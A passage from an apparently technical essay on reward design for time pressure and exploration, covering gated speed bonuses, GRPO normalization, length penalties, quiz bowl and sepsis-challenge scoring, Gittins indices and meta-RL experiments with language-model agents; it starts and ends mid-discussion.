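One way to prevent deliberate failure is to penalize every failed attempt as if it had used the full time allowed. If the limit is T steps, a success after t steps gets R − ct and a failure gets −cT, however early it happens. Adding the constant cT to every episode's reward doesn't change which policy is best. A success then gets R + c(T − t) and a failure gets 0, so this penalty is equivalent to a gated speed bonus.

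The gate gives the agent little reason to abandon a task it will probably fail, because a failed attempt receives the same reward whether it takes two steps or two hundred. With a 5% chance of success, each further step reduces the expected reward by only 5% of the step penalty c. If long failed runs account for much of the bill, the designer may want to keep a small step penalty outside the gate.

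The gate also does not distinguish a lucky guess from an answer the agent has checked. Suppose a right answer earns 1, plus a bonus of 0.25 if the agent answers at once. An agent that is 80% sure could check and become 95% sure. Answering now has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.00, and checking first has an expected reward of 0.95, so the agent guesses, and its error rate is 20% instead of 5%.

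An agent that is only 60% sure would check, since guessing would earn it 0.75. In general, guessing is better than checking only if the bonus exceeds q/p − 1, where p is the chance of being right now and q the chance after checking. A modest bonus therefore discourages checking on questions where the agent is already fairly confident. A designer who tests only whether the agent still investigates hard questions could easily miss this.

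Penalizing wrong answers can encourage the agent to check before answering. In the example, a penalty of more than a third of a point would be enough. But negative payoffs again give the agent a reason to stall. They also affect whether it abstains, which a later section covers.

### How group normalization magnifies a small bonus

It might seem safe to add a speed bonus so small that it could only break ties. With one common training method, it isn't. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, has a language model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with each other. Each answer gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely:

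advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose all four answers in a group are right, and a slight speed bonus gives them rewards of 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. The mean is 0.985 and the standard deviation is about 0.011, so the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. (Some software divides by n − 1 for the standard deviation, which gives ±1.16 and ±0.39.) Without the bonus, all four advantages would have been zero, so the only training signal from this group is speed. A bonus a hundred times smaller would give the same advantages.

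If one of the four answers is wrong, the speed bonus makes little difference among the correct ones. Rewards of 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0 give advantages of about +0.60, +0.58, +0.55 and −1.73. So the pressure for speed is strongest on questions the model usually gets right. This can teach the wrong policy, even though easy questions need less work.

A hypothetical agent answers at once half the time and is right in 85% of those cases. The other half of the time, it checks first and is right in 95% of cases. A right answer earns 1 if given at once and 0.99 if given after checking, so checking has the higher expected reward, 0.94 against 0.85. But about 66% of groups of four answers contain only right answers, and in those groups only quick answers get positive advantages. Averaged over all groups, a quick answer has an advantage of +0.44 and a checked one −0.44. Training would therefore push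 this agent toward answering at once, even though checking earns more reward on average.

A large length penalty can also give a correct answer a negative advantage, so that training makes it less likely. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), a group has three right answers and three wrong ones, and the penalty reduces the rewards of the right ones to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The advantage of the longest right answer drops from 1 to −0.17. *DRPO* avoids this by normalizing right and wrong answers separately, so a long right answer is reinforced less but never gets a negative advantage.

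A simpler way to keep small bonuses small is not to divide by the standard deviation. RLOO, an older method, only subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward. Under RLOO, the four right answers above would get advantages of about +0.02, +0.007, −0.007 and −0.02.

The same magnification can return through the reward formula. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses RLOO with this reward for a right answer:

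1 − α × σ((length − mean length) / standard deviation of length)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The mean and standard deviation come from the correct answers to the same question, so long answers to hard questions aren't penalized just for being longer than answers to easy ones. But this normalization also gives correct answers of 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 and 1,030 tokens the same penalties as answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000.

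### Comparing schedules on trained models

Two experiments each compared schedules on the same task. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems and allowed up to five attempts at each. After a wrong answer, the model saw only a message such as "try again". Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, trained a model that reasons in rounds. The model ends each round with either its final answer or a summary from which it starts the next round.

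In both experiments, only a right answer earned a reward. The table shows the reward for a right answer in each turn or round. The values for Yan's schedules use a five-round limit, as in Yan's main experiments.

| Schedule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential ("Try Again") | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Linear (both) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Quadratic (*InftyThink+*) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
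| Logarithmic (*InftyThink+*) | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

Liu and colleagues compared the exponential and linear schedules with a constant reward of 1. All three produced similar success rates, and the exponential one reduced the average number of actions by about 10%. They suggest that the model learned to think more carefully before each answer, which is possible, but they did not measure how carefully it thought.

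They also set the training algorithm's own discount factor to 1, so all the time pressure came from the schedule. This setting is easy to forget. If the algorithm treats every token as a step, a discount factor of 0.99 cuts the reward to 37% of its value after 100 tokens.

Yan and colleagues got worse results with the steep schedules, linear and logarithmic, than with the quadratic one. The model's average number of rounds fell much faster under the steep schedules. Late in training, its accuracy collapsed on all three sets of test problems with the linear schedule and fell clearly on two with the logarithmic one. The quadratic schedule was the most stable and gave the best final accuracy.

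With a limit of five, the linear schedule is the same in both experiments, but it did no visible harm in the "Try Again" setup and a great deal in *InftyThink+*. The most likely reason is that the models had different ways to save time. A "Try Again" episode continues after a wrong guess until the model is right or runs out of turns, so the model can't collect a reward by stopping early. In *InftyThink+*, the model decides when to stop, and its final answer stands even if another round would have corrected it. Results from tasks like "Try Again" are therefore weak evidence about whether a schedule is safe for an agent that chooses when to commit.

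Yan and colleagues gated their efficiency reward so that the model would not learn to stop early at the expense of accuracy, but their comparison shows that the gate was not enough. For a second round before answering to be worthwhile, it must raise the chance of being right by a relative 4% or so under the quadratic schedule, 25% under the linear one, and 36% under the logarithmic one. From an accuracy of 40%, that means reaching about 42%, 50% or 54%.

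Steepness can't be the whole explanation, because the sharpest collapse came with the linear schedule, which is less steep than the logarithmic one. Some of the damage may be ordinary training instability, and repeated runs of each schedule would help separate that from the effect of steepness.

Even the quadratic schedule reduced accuracy. With a reward for correctness alone, the smaller of Yan and colleagues' two models averaged 54.0% accuracy on four sets of test questions and took 100 seconds per question. Adding the quadratic efficiency reward cut the time to 48 seconds and the accuracy to 50.6%. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points on MATH500, the easiest set, and by 7 points on AIME24, a set of hard competition problems. This may well be a good trade for a chat assistant, but someone with a hard problem would probably wait another minute.

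The limit on rounds also affects the delay penalty, because the formula divides the number of extra rounds by that limit. A second round reduces the quadratic reward by 11% with a limit of three, 4% with a limit of five, and only 1% with a limit of ten. Raising the limit to allow more thought therefore also reduces the penalty for each round, perhaps unintentionally. When Yan and colleagues tried these three limits, the lowest gave the highest training reward but generally the worst accuracy on test problems. Tracking accuracy and time separately is therefore safer than judging a run by its combined reward.

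### Length penalties and lost accuracy

Most work on time pressure in language models concerns the length of their reasoning. The choice between answering now and reasoning further is similar to the choice between acting early and gathering evidence, though more reasoning brings in no outside evidence.

In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025), accuracy on a set of competition problems declined steadily as a length penalty in GRPO shortened the model's answers. A variant that adjusts the strength of the penalty kept accuracy stable. At about 94% accuracy, it used about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 7,000 for the ordinary penalty. So some of the text was unnecessary, but the ordinary penalty also removed reasoning the model needed.

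Gating did not solve this problem either. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) reports on a model that reasons in internal numerical states rather than words. The penalty applied only to right answers and averaged zero within each group, so that shortening every answer could not raise the group's total reward. The model still gave up accuracy for shorter reasoning, possibly because of group normalization. When every answer in a group is right, making the penalties average zero changes nothing, because normalization subtracts the mean anyway. Shorter answers still get positive advantages and longer ones negative advantages.

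*Know When to Stop* (2026) raises a more basic objection, which is that penalties on token count treat all length alike, including the complex reasoning that a hard problem needs. It proposes looking instead for the parts of a response where the answer drifts. This comes closer to measuring the value of information, since a designer wants to remove text that no longer improves the answer. However, it requires tracking the model's answer during the response, which is harder than counting tokens.

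The size of the penalty's effect is also uncertain. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) notes that many of these experiments train models with a tight limit on text length, which may shorten their reasoning even without a length reward. Response length can also rise and then fall during ordinary training. To measure the penalty's effect, a designer needs a second run with the same text limit but no penalty.

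### Two schedules with time windows

Quiz bowl is a team contest in which a moderator reads a question whose clues go from obscure to easy, and a player may interrupt at any moment to answer. Under one widely used set of rules, a right answer earns 15 points before a certain word in the question and 10 points after it. A player who interrupts with a wrong answer loses 5 points, but a wrong answer after the question ends loses nothing.

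If we ignore the opposing team for now and assume the last clue will make the answer certain, a player who waits for it earns 10 points. A player who interrupts in the early window with probability p of being right expects 15p − 5(1 − p) = 20p − 5 points, so interrupting is better if p is above 75%. After the window closes, interrupting is worth 15p − 5, which never beats waiting. For a player who is 80% sure, interrupting is worth 11 points just before the window closes and 7 just after, so the best decision switches from interrupting to waiting even though the clues have barely changed.

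An agent that knew when the window ended would learn to delay its guesses until just before then. Quiz bowl players can't do this because the moderator doesn't announce which word ends the window. A designer can get a similar effect by varying the window's length between episodes without telling the agent.

The effect of an early bonus also depends on the total reward for a right answer. In quiz bowl, a right answer also wins the team follow-up questions worth up to 30 points. If the team averages 15 points on these, waiting is worth 25 and interrupting is worth 35p − 5, which raises the confidence needed to interrupt from 75% to 86%. An opponent who might answer first lowers it again, as the section on races discusses.

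The second schedule comes from the 2019 PhysioNet challenge, described in *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2019). Teams wrote programs that decided, for every hour of a patient's stay in intensive care, whether to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Predicting sepsis earns up to 1 point if the prediction comes between 12 hours before onset and 3 hours after it. Predicting it earlier, or for a patient who never develops it, loses at most 0.05 points per hour. Failing to predict it for a patient with sepsis loses up to 2 points per hour.

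Reyna and colleagues explain this shape in the journal paper on the challenge, *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (2020). Late treatment can be fatal, while false alarms wear out staff and lead to unnecessary antibiotics. The reward for an alarm peaks 6 hours before onset, and the penalty for not raising one grows from then on. They add that a hospital can change the values to suit its priorities.

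The schedule penalizes early alarms very lightly. Rewards and penalties change linearly, so from 12 hours before onset to 3 hours after, a continuous alarm earns 7.5 points in total and silence loses 10, a difference of 17.5. For a patient who develops sepsis near the end of a 40-hour stay, also sounding the alarm during the 24 earlier hours would lose only 1.2 points. If the patient never develops sepsis, 40 hours of alarm lose 2 points. A program that had to choose between constant alarm and constant silence should therefore choose the alarm once the chance of sepsis exceeds 2/18.3, or about 11%. The average chance in the public data was about 7%.

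A model trained on this schedule raised alarms very early. Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry (2019), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, weighted each hour by how much the prediction changed the score, then chose the alarm threshold that scored highest. Among the patients with sepsis whom the model caught, the median first alarm came 27 hours before onset, far outside the rewarded window. The model also raised at least one alarm for 45% of the patients who never developed sepsis. It finished sixth out of 78 entries.

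Hammoud and colleagues attribute the early alarms to the weights. The hour of onset has 33 times the weight of an hour more than 12 hours earlier, so the model can gain by raising its estimate slightly at onset even if it raises many earlier estimates a lot. Consistent with this explanation, 283 of the 407 patients with sepsis and long enough records had a higher estimated risk 15 hours before onset than at onset. However, they did not train the same model with a different weight schedule, so some of the early alarms may come from the model or the data.

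The schedule also scores each hour separately, as if the program could withdraw an alarm an hour later with almost no penalty. On a ward, the first alarm may already have sent a nurse to the bedside or started a course of antibiotics. If staff will act on the first alarm, the designer should treat it as the commitment and score its timing once per patient. The penalty for a false or very early alarm should reflect the burden of the response.

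## Training agents to explore when early rounds also count

In the server example, the agent checks the logs first and earns its whole reward when it commits. In other tasks, the agent earns reward in every round and can learn about an option only by using it. For example, an agent that orders parts for a factory finds out how reliable a new supplier is by placing an order, and if the supplier fails to deliver, the factory is short of parts that day.

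The price of evidence is then the reward the agent gives up in the current round. Suppose a safe option pays 0.8 every round. An untried option pays either 1 every round or 0 every round, with equal chance, so a single try shows which. Trying it earns 0.5 on average in the first round, 0.3 less than the safe option. Half the time, the agent then earns an extra 0.2 in every later round. Otherwise it returns to the safe option and loses nothing more. The average gain is 0.1 per later round, and with a discount factor γ, all the later rounds together count as much as γ/(1 − γ) rounds now. Trying the option is therefore worthwhile if

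0.1 × γ/(1 − γ) > 0.3

which means γ above 0.75. With a fixed number of equally important rounds, trying is worthwhile if there are more than four. The two answers agree, since a factor of 0.75, read as the chance that the task continues, gives a task of four rounds on average.

If an agent will face 100 equally important rounds but its designer trains it with a discount factor of γ = 0.7, the policy that maximizes the training reward takes the safe option every time and earns 80 in total. Trying the other option first would earn 89.6 on average.

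### What an untried option is worth

In the 1970s John Gittins and David Jones found a way to score an uncertain option with a single number. That number, the option's Gittins index, is the safe payoff per round at which an agent would be indifferent between trying the option and taking the safe payoff forever. Scully and Terenin (2025) describe the idea in *The Gittins Index* as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. The index of the untried option above is 1/(2 − γ), which is 0.8 when γ is 0.75 and 0.91 when γ is 0.9.

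Most options don't reveal themselves in one try. Suppose an option pays 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and the agent starts out thinking every probability equally likely (a uniform prior). Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, finds the index by picking a candidate safe payoff λ and solving

V(s, n) = max{ s/n − λ + γ[(s/n) V(s + 1, n + 1) + (1 − s/n) V(s, n + 1)], 0 }

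s/n is the agent's current estimate of the chance of success. With a uniform prior, s starts at 1 and n at 2. Each try adds 1 to n, and each success also adds 1 to s. V is what the agent gains over taking λ forever. If V is above 0, λ is below the index. If V is 0, λ is at or above it. Repeatedly halving the range of candidate λ values therefore closes in on the index.

| γ | Index when untried | After one success | After one failure |
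|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

The values for 0.75 come from Gittins's 1979 paper, as reprinted in *Gittens Index* (2019). The untried option has the same 50% average chance of success in every row. The rows differ only in how long the agent can keep using a good option once it has found one. At γ = 0.99, the agent should turn down a safe payoff of 0.86 to try an option that will probably do worse.

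The last column shows why an agent shouldn't be judged by its unlucky cases. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) states that, with one sure payoff and one uncertain option, the best rule is to try the uncertain option while its index is above the sure payoff and avoid it otherwise. If the sure payoff is 0.6 and γ is 0.9, the agent tries the uncertain option. If that first try fails, the agent never goes back, because it learns nothing new from taking the sure payoff. An ideal agent therefore has a 10% chance of abandoning an option that really succeeds 90% of the time after a single try. At γ = 0.99, the agent would try again after that first failure.

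Two options with the same average can also have different indices. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) shows that the less an agent knows about an option, the more the option is worth trying. According to *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019), when agents are very patient and rewards are normally distributed, the index comes close to a percentile of the agent's belief about the option's true average. At γ = 0.99, it is roughly the 99th percentile, which means the agent sees about a 1% chance that the true average is higher.

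When there are several uncertain options, the best policy is to use the one with the highest Gittins index, provided that options stay unchanged while the agent uses others, the discount factor is constant, and there is no fixed end. *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* (Chakravorty and Mahajan, 2014) explains that this takes much less computation, because each index depends on one option alone, while a calculation over all options together grows exponentially with their number. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) shows that with a fixed number of rounds the index rule is no longer optimal in general, although with two options and few rounds it was almost indistinguishable from the best policy.

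The index also works when each look has a fee and the agent keeps only one prize. In an example from Scully and Terenin, an agent already holds a prize of 10 and can open two boxes for a fee of 1 each. One box holds 14 half the time, the other holds 18 a fifth of the time, and both are otherwise empty. An agent that plans one step ahead opens the 14 box first and earns 11.3 on average. An agent that follows the index opens the 18 box first, because its index is 13 and the other box's is 12, and earns 11.4 on average. The gap is small here but can be arbitrarily large in other cases.

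### When maximizing total reward trains exploration away

Outside simple problems, nobody can calculate an index for every option, so designers try to train agents to explore. In meta-reinforcement learning, the designer trains an agent on many tasks and lets it attempt each one several times with a memory of its earlier attempts. Training changes the agent's policy only between tasks, so within a task the agent can improve only by using what it remembers. A policy that explores well in early attempts can therefore earn more reward in later ones.

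Norman and Clune showed in *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2024) that rewarding an agent for its total over all attempts can fail to teach the right balance between exploring and exploiting, however long training lasts, although in principle it should. Early in training, the agent does not yet know how to use what it finds. If exploring also means giving up immediate reward, it lowers the total, and training teaches the agent to avoid it. The agent then never gets the experience that could have taught it to use its discoveries.

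When the safe option gives 0.8 per round, exploring is worthwhile only if the agent reliably uses what it learns. If the agent tries the other option and then makes the right choice in a fraction r of later rounds, its average reward in those rounds is 0.4 + 0.5r. An agent that chooses at random after its discovery averages 0.65, well below the 0.8 it would get by never trying. At γ = 0.9, trying the other option gives a higher total discounted reward only if r is above about 87%, so a designer could set the discount factor correctly and still train an agent that never explores.

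Norman and Clune's remedy, First-Explore, trains two policies. The exploit policy learns to earn as much reward as possible in one episode, given a record of earlier exploration. The explore policy learns to produce episodes that help the exploit policy do better than before, regardless of the reward earned while exploring. The explore policy is therefore not penalized for giving up reward early in training, when the exploit policy still makes poor use of discoveries. After training, Norman and Clune try different numbers of exploring episodes before switching to the exploit policy and keep the number that earns the highest total reward.

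Norman and Clune compared First-Explore with methods that train one policy on total reward. In the simplest task, the agent chose among several options 100 times. One option always gave a reward of 0.5, and the others gave 0 on average, though some gave much more. Four of five runs of RL², a standard method, learned to take the sure 0.5 every time. RL² averaged a total reward of 56, and First-Explore averaged 128. When they reduced the sure reward to 0, RL² did well, even though this version gives strictly less reward.

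In a second task, agents moved around a grid that contained hidden rewards between −4 and 2. A newly found reward averaged −1, but a third of the rewards were positive, averaging +1, and the agent could collect those again in each later episode. Finding a new reward therefore raised the expected total only if the agent could use it in more than three later episodes. First-Explore earned 2.0 over ten episodes, while the best of three standard methods earned 0.2, mostly by hardly moving.

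The third task was a maze with three visible goals, each with a 30% chance of giving a reward of +1 and otherwise giving −1. Visiting an untested goal lost 0.4 on average, but an agent that found a good one could return to it in the remaining episodes, out of four in total. The best possible policy tries one goal, tries a second if the first is bad, and stops visiting goals if both are bad, for an average of 0.64. First-Explore earned 0.47. Two of the three standard methods learned to spin in place and earned exactly 0.

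First-Explore also beat the standard methods on the versions that required no sacrifice, so part of its lead must come from something else, perhaps its different training method. But the standard methods improved so much without the sacrifice that Norman and Clune's explanation of why those methods failed is convincing. Norman and Clune acknowledge a serious weakness in their remedy. Because the explore policy ignores its own reward, a penalty for harmful actions has little effect on it. Their example is a cooking robot that tries out mistakes that endanger people in the kitchen.

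### Can exploration emerge from reward alone?

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) proposed, more optimistically, that an agent trained only to maximize reward will explore if three conditions hold. Tasks must repeat so that what the agent learns stays useful, the agent must remember earlier episodes, and training must credit early actions for rewards that arrive much later.

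The experiments tested each condition on a small language model that chose among three options, with a random policy scoring 0 and a perfect one 1. The agent scored 0.70 when each task lasted 30 episodes on average, 0.33 with three episodes per task, and 0.04 with one. Shrinking its memory from 1,024 tokens to 32 lowered the score to about 0. In this setting, the agent needed both repeated episodes of the same task and the longer memory to score well.

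In the third condition, the discount factor between episodes was 0, so the agent had no reason to prefer an unfamiliar option to a familiar one with the same average. Surprisingly, it still explored, with no appreciable loss of reward. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model's estimates vary almost randomly when it has little experience, which leads it to try different options. This resembles Thompson sampling, an old method that draws a random plausible value for each option and picks the option with the highest. They have not shown that this is the mechanism, and relying on it would be risky. In a grid where the agent had to find its way to a goal, removing credit across episodes cut the score from 0.67 to 0.41.

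These agents may have escaped Norman and Clune's trap because Rentschler and Roberts trained them on recorded episodes in which every action was random. The agents therefore kept seeing the rewards from unfamiliar options, even if their own policies would rarely have chosen them. An agent that learns from its own choices loses this information as soon as it stops exploring. The experiment shows that a reward for exploring is not always necessary, but random actions in the training data had already provided some of the exploration.

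### Better averages, more lasting failures

Norman and Clune's failed agents were easy to spot because they earned so little. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a failure that is harder to spot because the agents' average reward went up.

Two sizes of the language model Qwen 2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, were trained to choose repeatedly among five options with noisy payoffs. In each round, the model was given a record of how often it had used each option and the average payoff so far, then wrote out its reasoning and named its next choice. Training tasks lasted 50 rounds, and tests lasted up to 300.

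Chen and colleagues compared three reward signals for reinforcement learning:

- the payoff the model actually received
- a score for the true quality of its choice, from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, which removes the luck in the payoff
- a reward of 1 if its choice matched that of UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each option's average, with larger bonuses for options it has tried less

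They also trained models by supervised learning on worked examples of UCB's calculations. The table shows results for the larger model over 64 test tasks of 300 rounds. A lasting failure is a task in which the agent never chose the best option from round 150 onward. The greedy baseline always picks the option with the highest average so far.

| Policy | Average reward | Rounds on the best option | Lasting failures |
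|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0 of 64 |
| Trained on payoffs | 1.01 | 79.8% | 3 of 64 |
| Trained on true quality | 1.01 | 81.1% | 4 of 64 |
| Trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 6 of 64 |
| Supervised on UCB | 1.05 | 81.3% | 4 of 64 |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 80.6% | 3 of 64 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0 of 64 |
| Greedy baseline | 1.01 | 71.7% | 16 of 64 |

Every form of training raised the average reward. Regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option, fell to about the level of the standard algorithms. The smaller model was harder to train and did not improve when rewarded for true quality, but it did learn from UCB's choices.

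Every form of training also produced lasting failures, some of them early. In five of the 64 tasks, the model that learned to match UCB stopped choosing the best option by round 50 and never chose it again. Within a task, the trained models tended to choose the best option either almost always or hardly ever.

The counts are small, and a difference of three tasks against six could easily be chance. The model trained on payoffs had no more lasting failures than UCB. Nor does the untrained model's clean record mean that it explored wisely. It picked the option with the best average in only 65% of rounds, so it wandered too much to abandon anything. The evidence for a greedier strategy is stronger in the reasoning that the UCB-trained model wrote down. In 98% of cases it used a version of UCB's formula with one important change:

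UCB: average + C × √(log t / N)
The model: average + C × √(log(N + 1) / N)

N is how often the agent has tried the option, t is the round number, and C is a constant, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.5 for UCB. For an option the agent has tried twice, UCB's bonus is 0.70 at round 50 and 0.84 at round 300, and it keeps growing, so UCB will eventually try the option again. The model's bonus stays at 0.37 however many rounds pass, so if the first two tries were unlucky, the model may never try the option again.

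The reward helps explain the change. As UCB becomes more certain, it nearly always picks the option with the best average. A model that does the same from early on matches UCB in most rounds and collects most of the reward, but it misses the few exploratory choices that matter most.

A higher average reward can hide an agent's failure to explore enough, because a hasty agent saves a little in every task and loses a lot in a few. Suppose a careful agent explores for 20 more rounds than a hasty one, losing 0.5 in each, or 10 per task. The hasty agent settles on a wrong option in 10% of tasks and loses 0.5 in every round of those, which averages 0.05 per round across all tasks. That adds up to 2.5 over 50 rounds, 10 over 200, and 15 over 300, so the hasty agent does better on average in tasks shorter than 200 rounds. Training on 50-round tasks would therefore favor it even if the tasks it later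 faced were much longer.

The baselines show the same drift. After 50 rounds, the greedy baseline led Thompson sampling by 0.91 to 0.77. It still led slightly after 300 rounds, by 1.01 to 1.00, even though it failed permanently in a quarter of its tasks. The trained models were also still doing well on average at 300 rounds. Whether they stopped exploring too soon therefore depends on how long the real task lasts and whether the user can accept a few very bad outcomes for a slightly better average.

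### Discounting across attempts

More recent work applies meta-reinforcement learning to language agents that get several attempts at the same task. These agents explore by risking a whole attempt, which differs from searching further before answering a single question.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a model up to three attempts at a task. After a failure, the model wrote a short reflection that it could read on the next attempt. A success ended the task. They used one discount factor within an attempt and a separate one across attempts. With a cross-attempt factor of 0.6, a success is worth 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third. A lower cross-attempt factor gives the agent more reason to succeed on the first attempt and less room to use that attempt to gather information.

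The table compares their method with GiGPO, the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method they tested. Both methods used the same number of attempts for each training update. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, MineSweeper hides mines under a grid, and Webshop is a simulated online store.

| Task | GiGPO: first attempt | GiGPO: within three | Meta-RL: first attempt | Meta-RL: within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
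| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, the meta-trained agent succeeded less often than the ordinary agent on the first attempt but much more often on later ones. With these success rates, the meta-trained agent is the better choice for MineSweeper if success on each further attempt is worth more than about 36% as much as success on the previous attempt. For Webshop, the threshold is about 33%. The ordinary agent is therefore better for a user who will leave after one failed purchase.

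Jiang and colleagues also trained separate agents with different cross-attempt factors. A factor of 0.6 gave the most success within three attempts on Sokoban and Webshop, and 0.9 was better on MineSweeper, where an agent has more to discover. These lower factors worked better although success within three attempts counts a late success as fully as an early one, which corresponds to a factor of 1. They probably helped by making it easier to identify during training which actions had mattered. The best factor for training is therefore not always the one that describes the task, and a designer may need to try several and compare the results at the task's true factor.

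Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, went further and rewarded improvement. Each attempt earns its own score minus the score of the attempt before. Added up over three attempts, the earlier scores cancel and only the last one remains, so an agent loses nothing by failing twice on the way to a success. (In practice Yang and colleagues used a cross-attempt factor of 0.6, which leaves the first attempt's own score a weight of about 0.4.)

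Between the first attempt and the fifth, the agent's success rate rose from 40.6% to 77.3% in Sokoban and from 66.4% to 100% in Webshop. These figures count a task as solved if any attempt so far has succeeded, so they would rise somewhat even if the agent learned nothing between attempts. Comparing it with an agent trained on the sum of its scores is a fairer test. The agent rewarded for improvement did only slightly better in a set of simulated household tasks, at 91.4% against 89.8%, but much better in Webshop, where the other agent gained just 0.8 points over its attempts. Jiang and colleagues' agent, also trained on summed scores, had gained 21 points there, so the other agent's small gain may come from the training setup as much as from the reward.

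If the reward counts only the last attempt, an agent loses no reward by exploring in the earlier ones. This is appropriate when the early attempts take place in a simulator, or when a failed attempt does no harm. If every attempt places a real order, the reward should include the losses from early attempts at full weight.

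## Teaching language-model agents when to stop looking

Many language-model agents can give only one final answer, but can search, read files or run tests any number of times first. The right time to stop depends on how likely the agent's current answer is to be right, how much another step would improve those odds, and how much reward that step would take away. The designer can state the reward penalty in the prompt, but the agent usually has to estimate the other two.

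### Three boxes and a discount

Ding and colleagues began with a task in which the agent doesn't have to estimate anything. One of three boxes holds a prize worth 1. The agent can check a box, which multiplies its final reward by γ, or name a box, which ends the game.

Suppose the boxes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Naming the first box at once is worth 0.5. If the agent checks that box instead, half the time it finds the prize and earns γ. The other half of the time the box is empty, and the remaining two have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The agent can then name the likelier one, which is worth 0.6, or check it, which settles the matter and is worth γ. Checking first is therefore worth

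γ × (0.5 + 0.5 × max{0.6, γ})

When γ is 0.6 or less, the value of looking first is at most 0.48, which is below the 0.5 from committing at once. Above 0.6, the value of looking first is 0.5γ + 0.5γ², which exceeds 0.5 once γ passes about 0.618. The agent should therefore commit at once only when γ is below about 0.618.

Ding and colleagues also give a shorter rule: commit when the top probability exceeds γ. That would put the threshold for γ at 0.5. With γ at 0.55, an agent following the rule would check first and earn 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 on average, whereas committing immediately would earn 0.5. The rule is exact for two boxes, because one check reveals where the prize is, but with three boxes, finding one empty still leaves two possibilities. Their full algorithm, which they used to judge the model, gets the right threshold by solving the smaller sets of boxes first and working backward.

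The model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and it played 100 games with varied discounts and uneven probabilities.

| Probabilities in the prompt | Reasoning before each move | Games matching the best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 11% | 0.441 |
| No | Yes | 23% | 0.476 |
| Yes | No | 20% | 0.436 |
| Yes | Yes | 94% | 0.625 |

The best policy earned 0.649. The jump from 23% to 94% partly reflects missing information, since a player who hasn't seen the probabilities can't know which box to check first. Comparing 20% with 94% better tests whether the model can do the calculation, because it had the probabilities both times. In one game the probabilities were 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and γ was 0.2. Without reasoning, the model checked the first box, then the second, and then named the third. Checking in that order is worth about 0.05 on average. With reasoning, the model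 calculated that checking the second box was worth 0.192 and naming it was worth 0.68, so it named the second box.

Even a small model can find the right stopping point if someone gives it the numbers and lets it reason, but in most real tasks nobody has those numbers.

### A discount that left a habit in place

In the task where the model answers factual questions from memory or after one lookup, the best policy is to look up whenever γ times the chance of being right after a lookup is at least the chance of being right from memory. If lookups lead to a right answer 58% of the time and γ is 0.5, the model should look up when its chance of being right from memory is 29% or lower.

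The model was poor at estimating its chance of answering correctly. When Ding and colleagues asked it to state its confidence, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was about 62 percentage points. They fitted a correction on separate questions, which reduced the gap to 3 points, and put the corrected figure in the prompt. The average reward rose only slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293, but the model also looked things up more often when lookups reduced the reward a little and less often when they reduced it a lot. Without the corrected figure, it barely adjusted to the discount, and tended to answer if it could produce a plausible name and look up otherwise. With reasoning switched off, it looked up 97.7% of the questions regardless of the discount, and its average reward was 0.244.

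In the data-file task, the file's name offers clues to the three layout facts the agent needs. Guessing the most likely value from the name is right about 67% of the time for each fact, and all three guesses are right about 30% of the time. Ding and colleagues varied the penalty for running the code relative to the penalty for a unit test of one fact.

That ratio should decide what the agent does first. Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.8. The agent could run all three tests and then the code, or it could run the code on its best guess and run the tests only if the code fails.

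- If a run is as expensive as half a test, it multiplies the reward by about 0.89. Testing first is worth 0.46 and running the code first is worth 0.55.
- If a run is as expensive as four tests, it multiplies the reward by about 0.41. Testing first is worth 0.21 and running the code first is worth 0.18.

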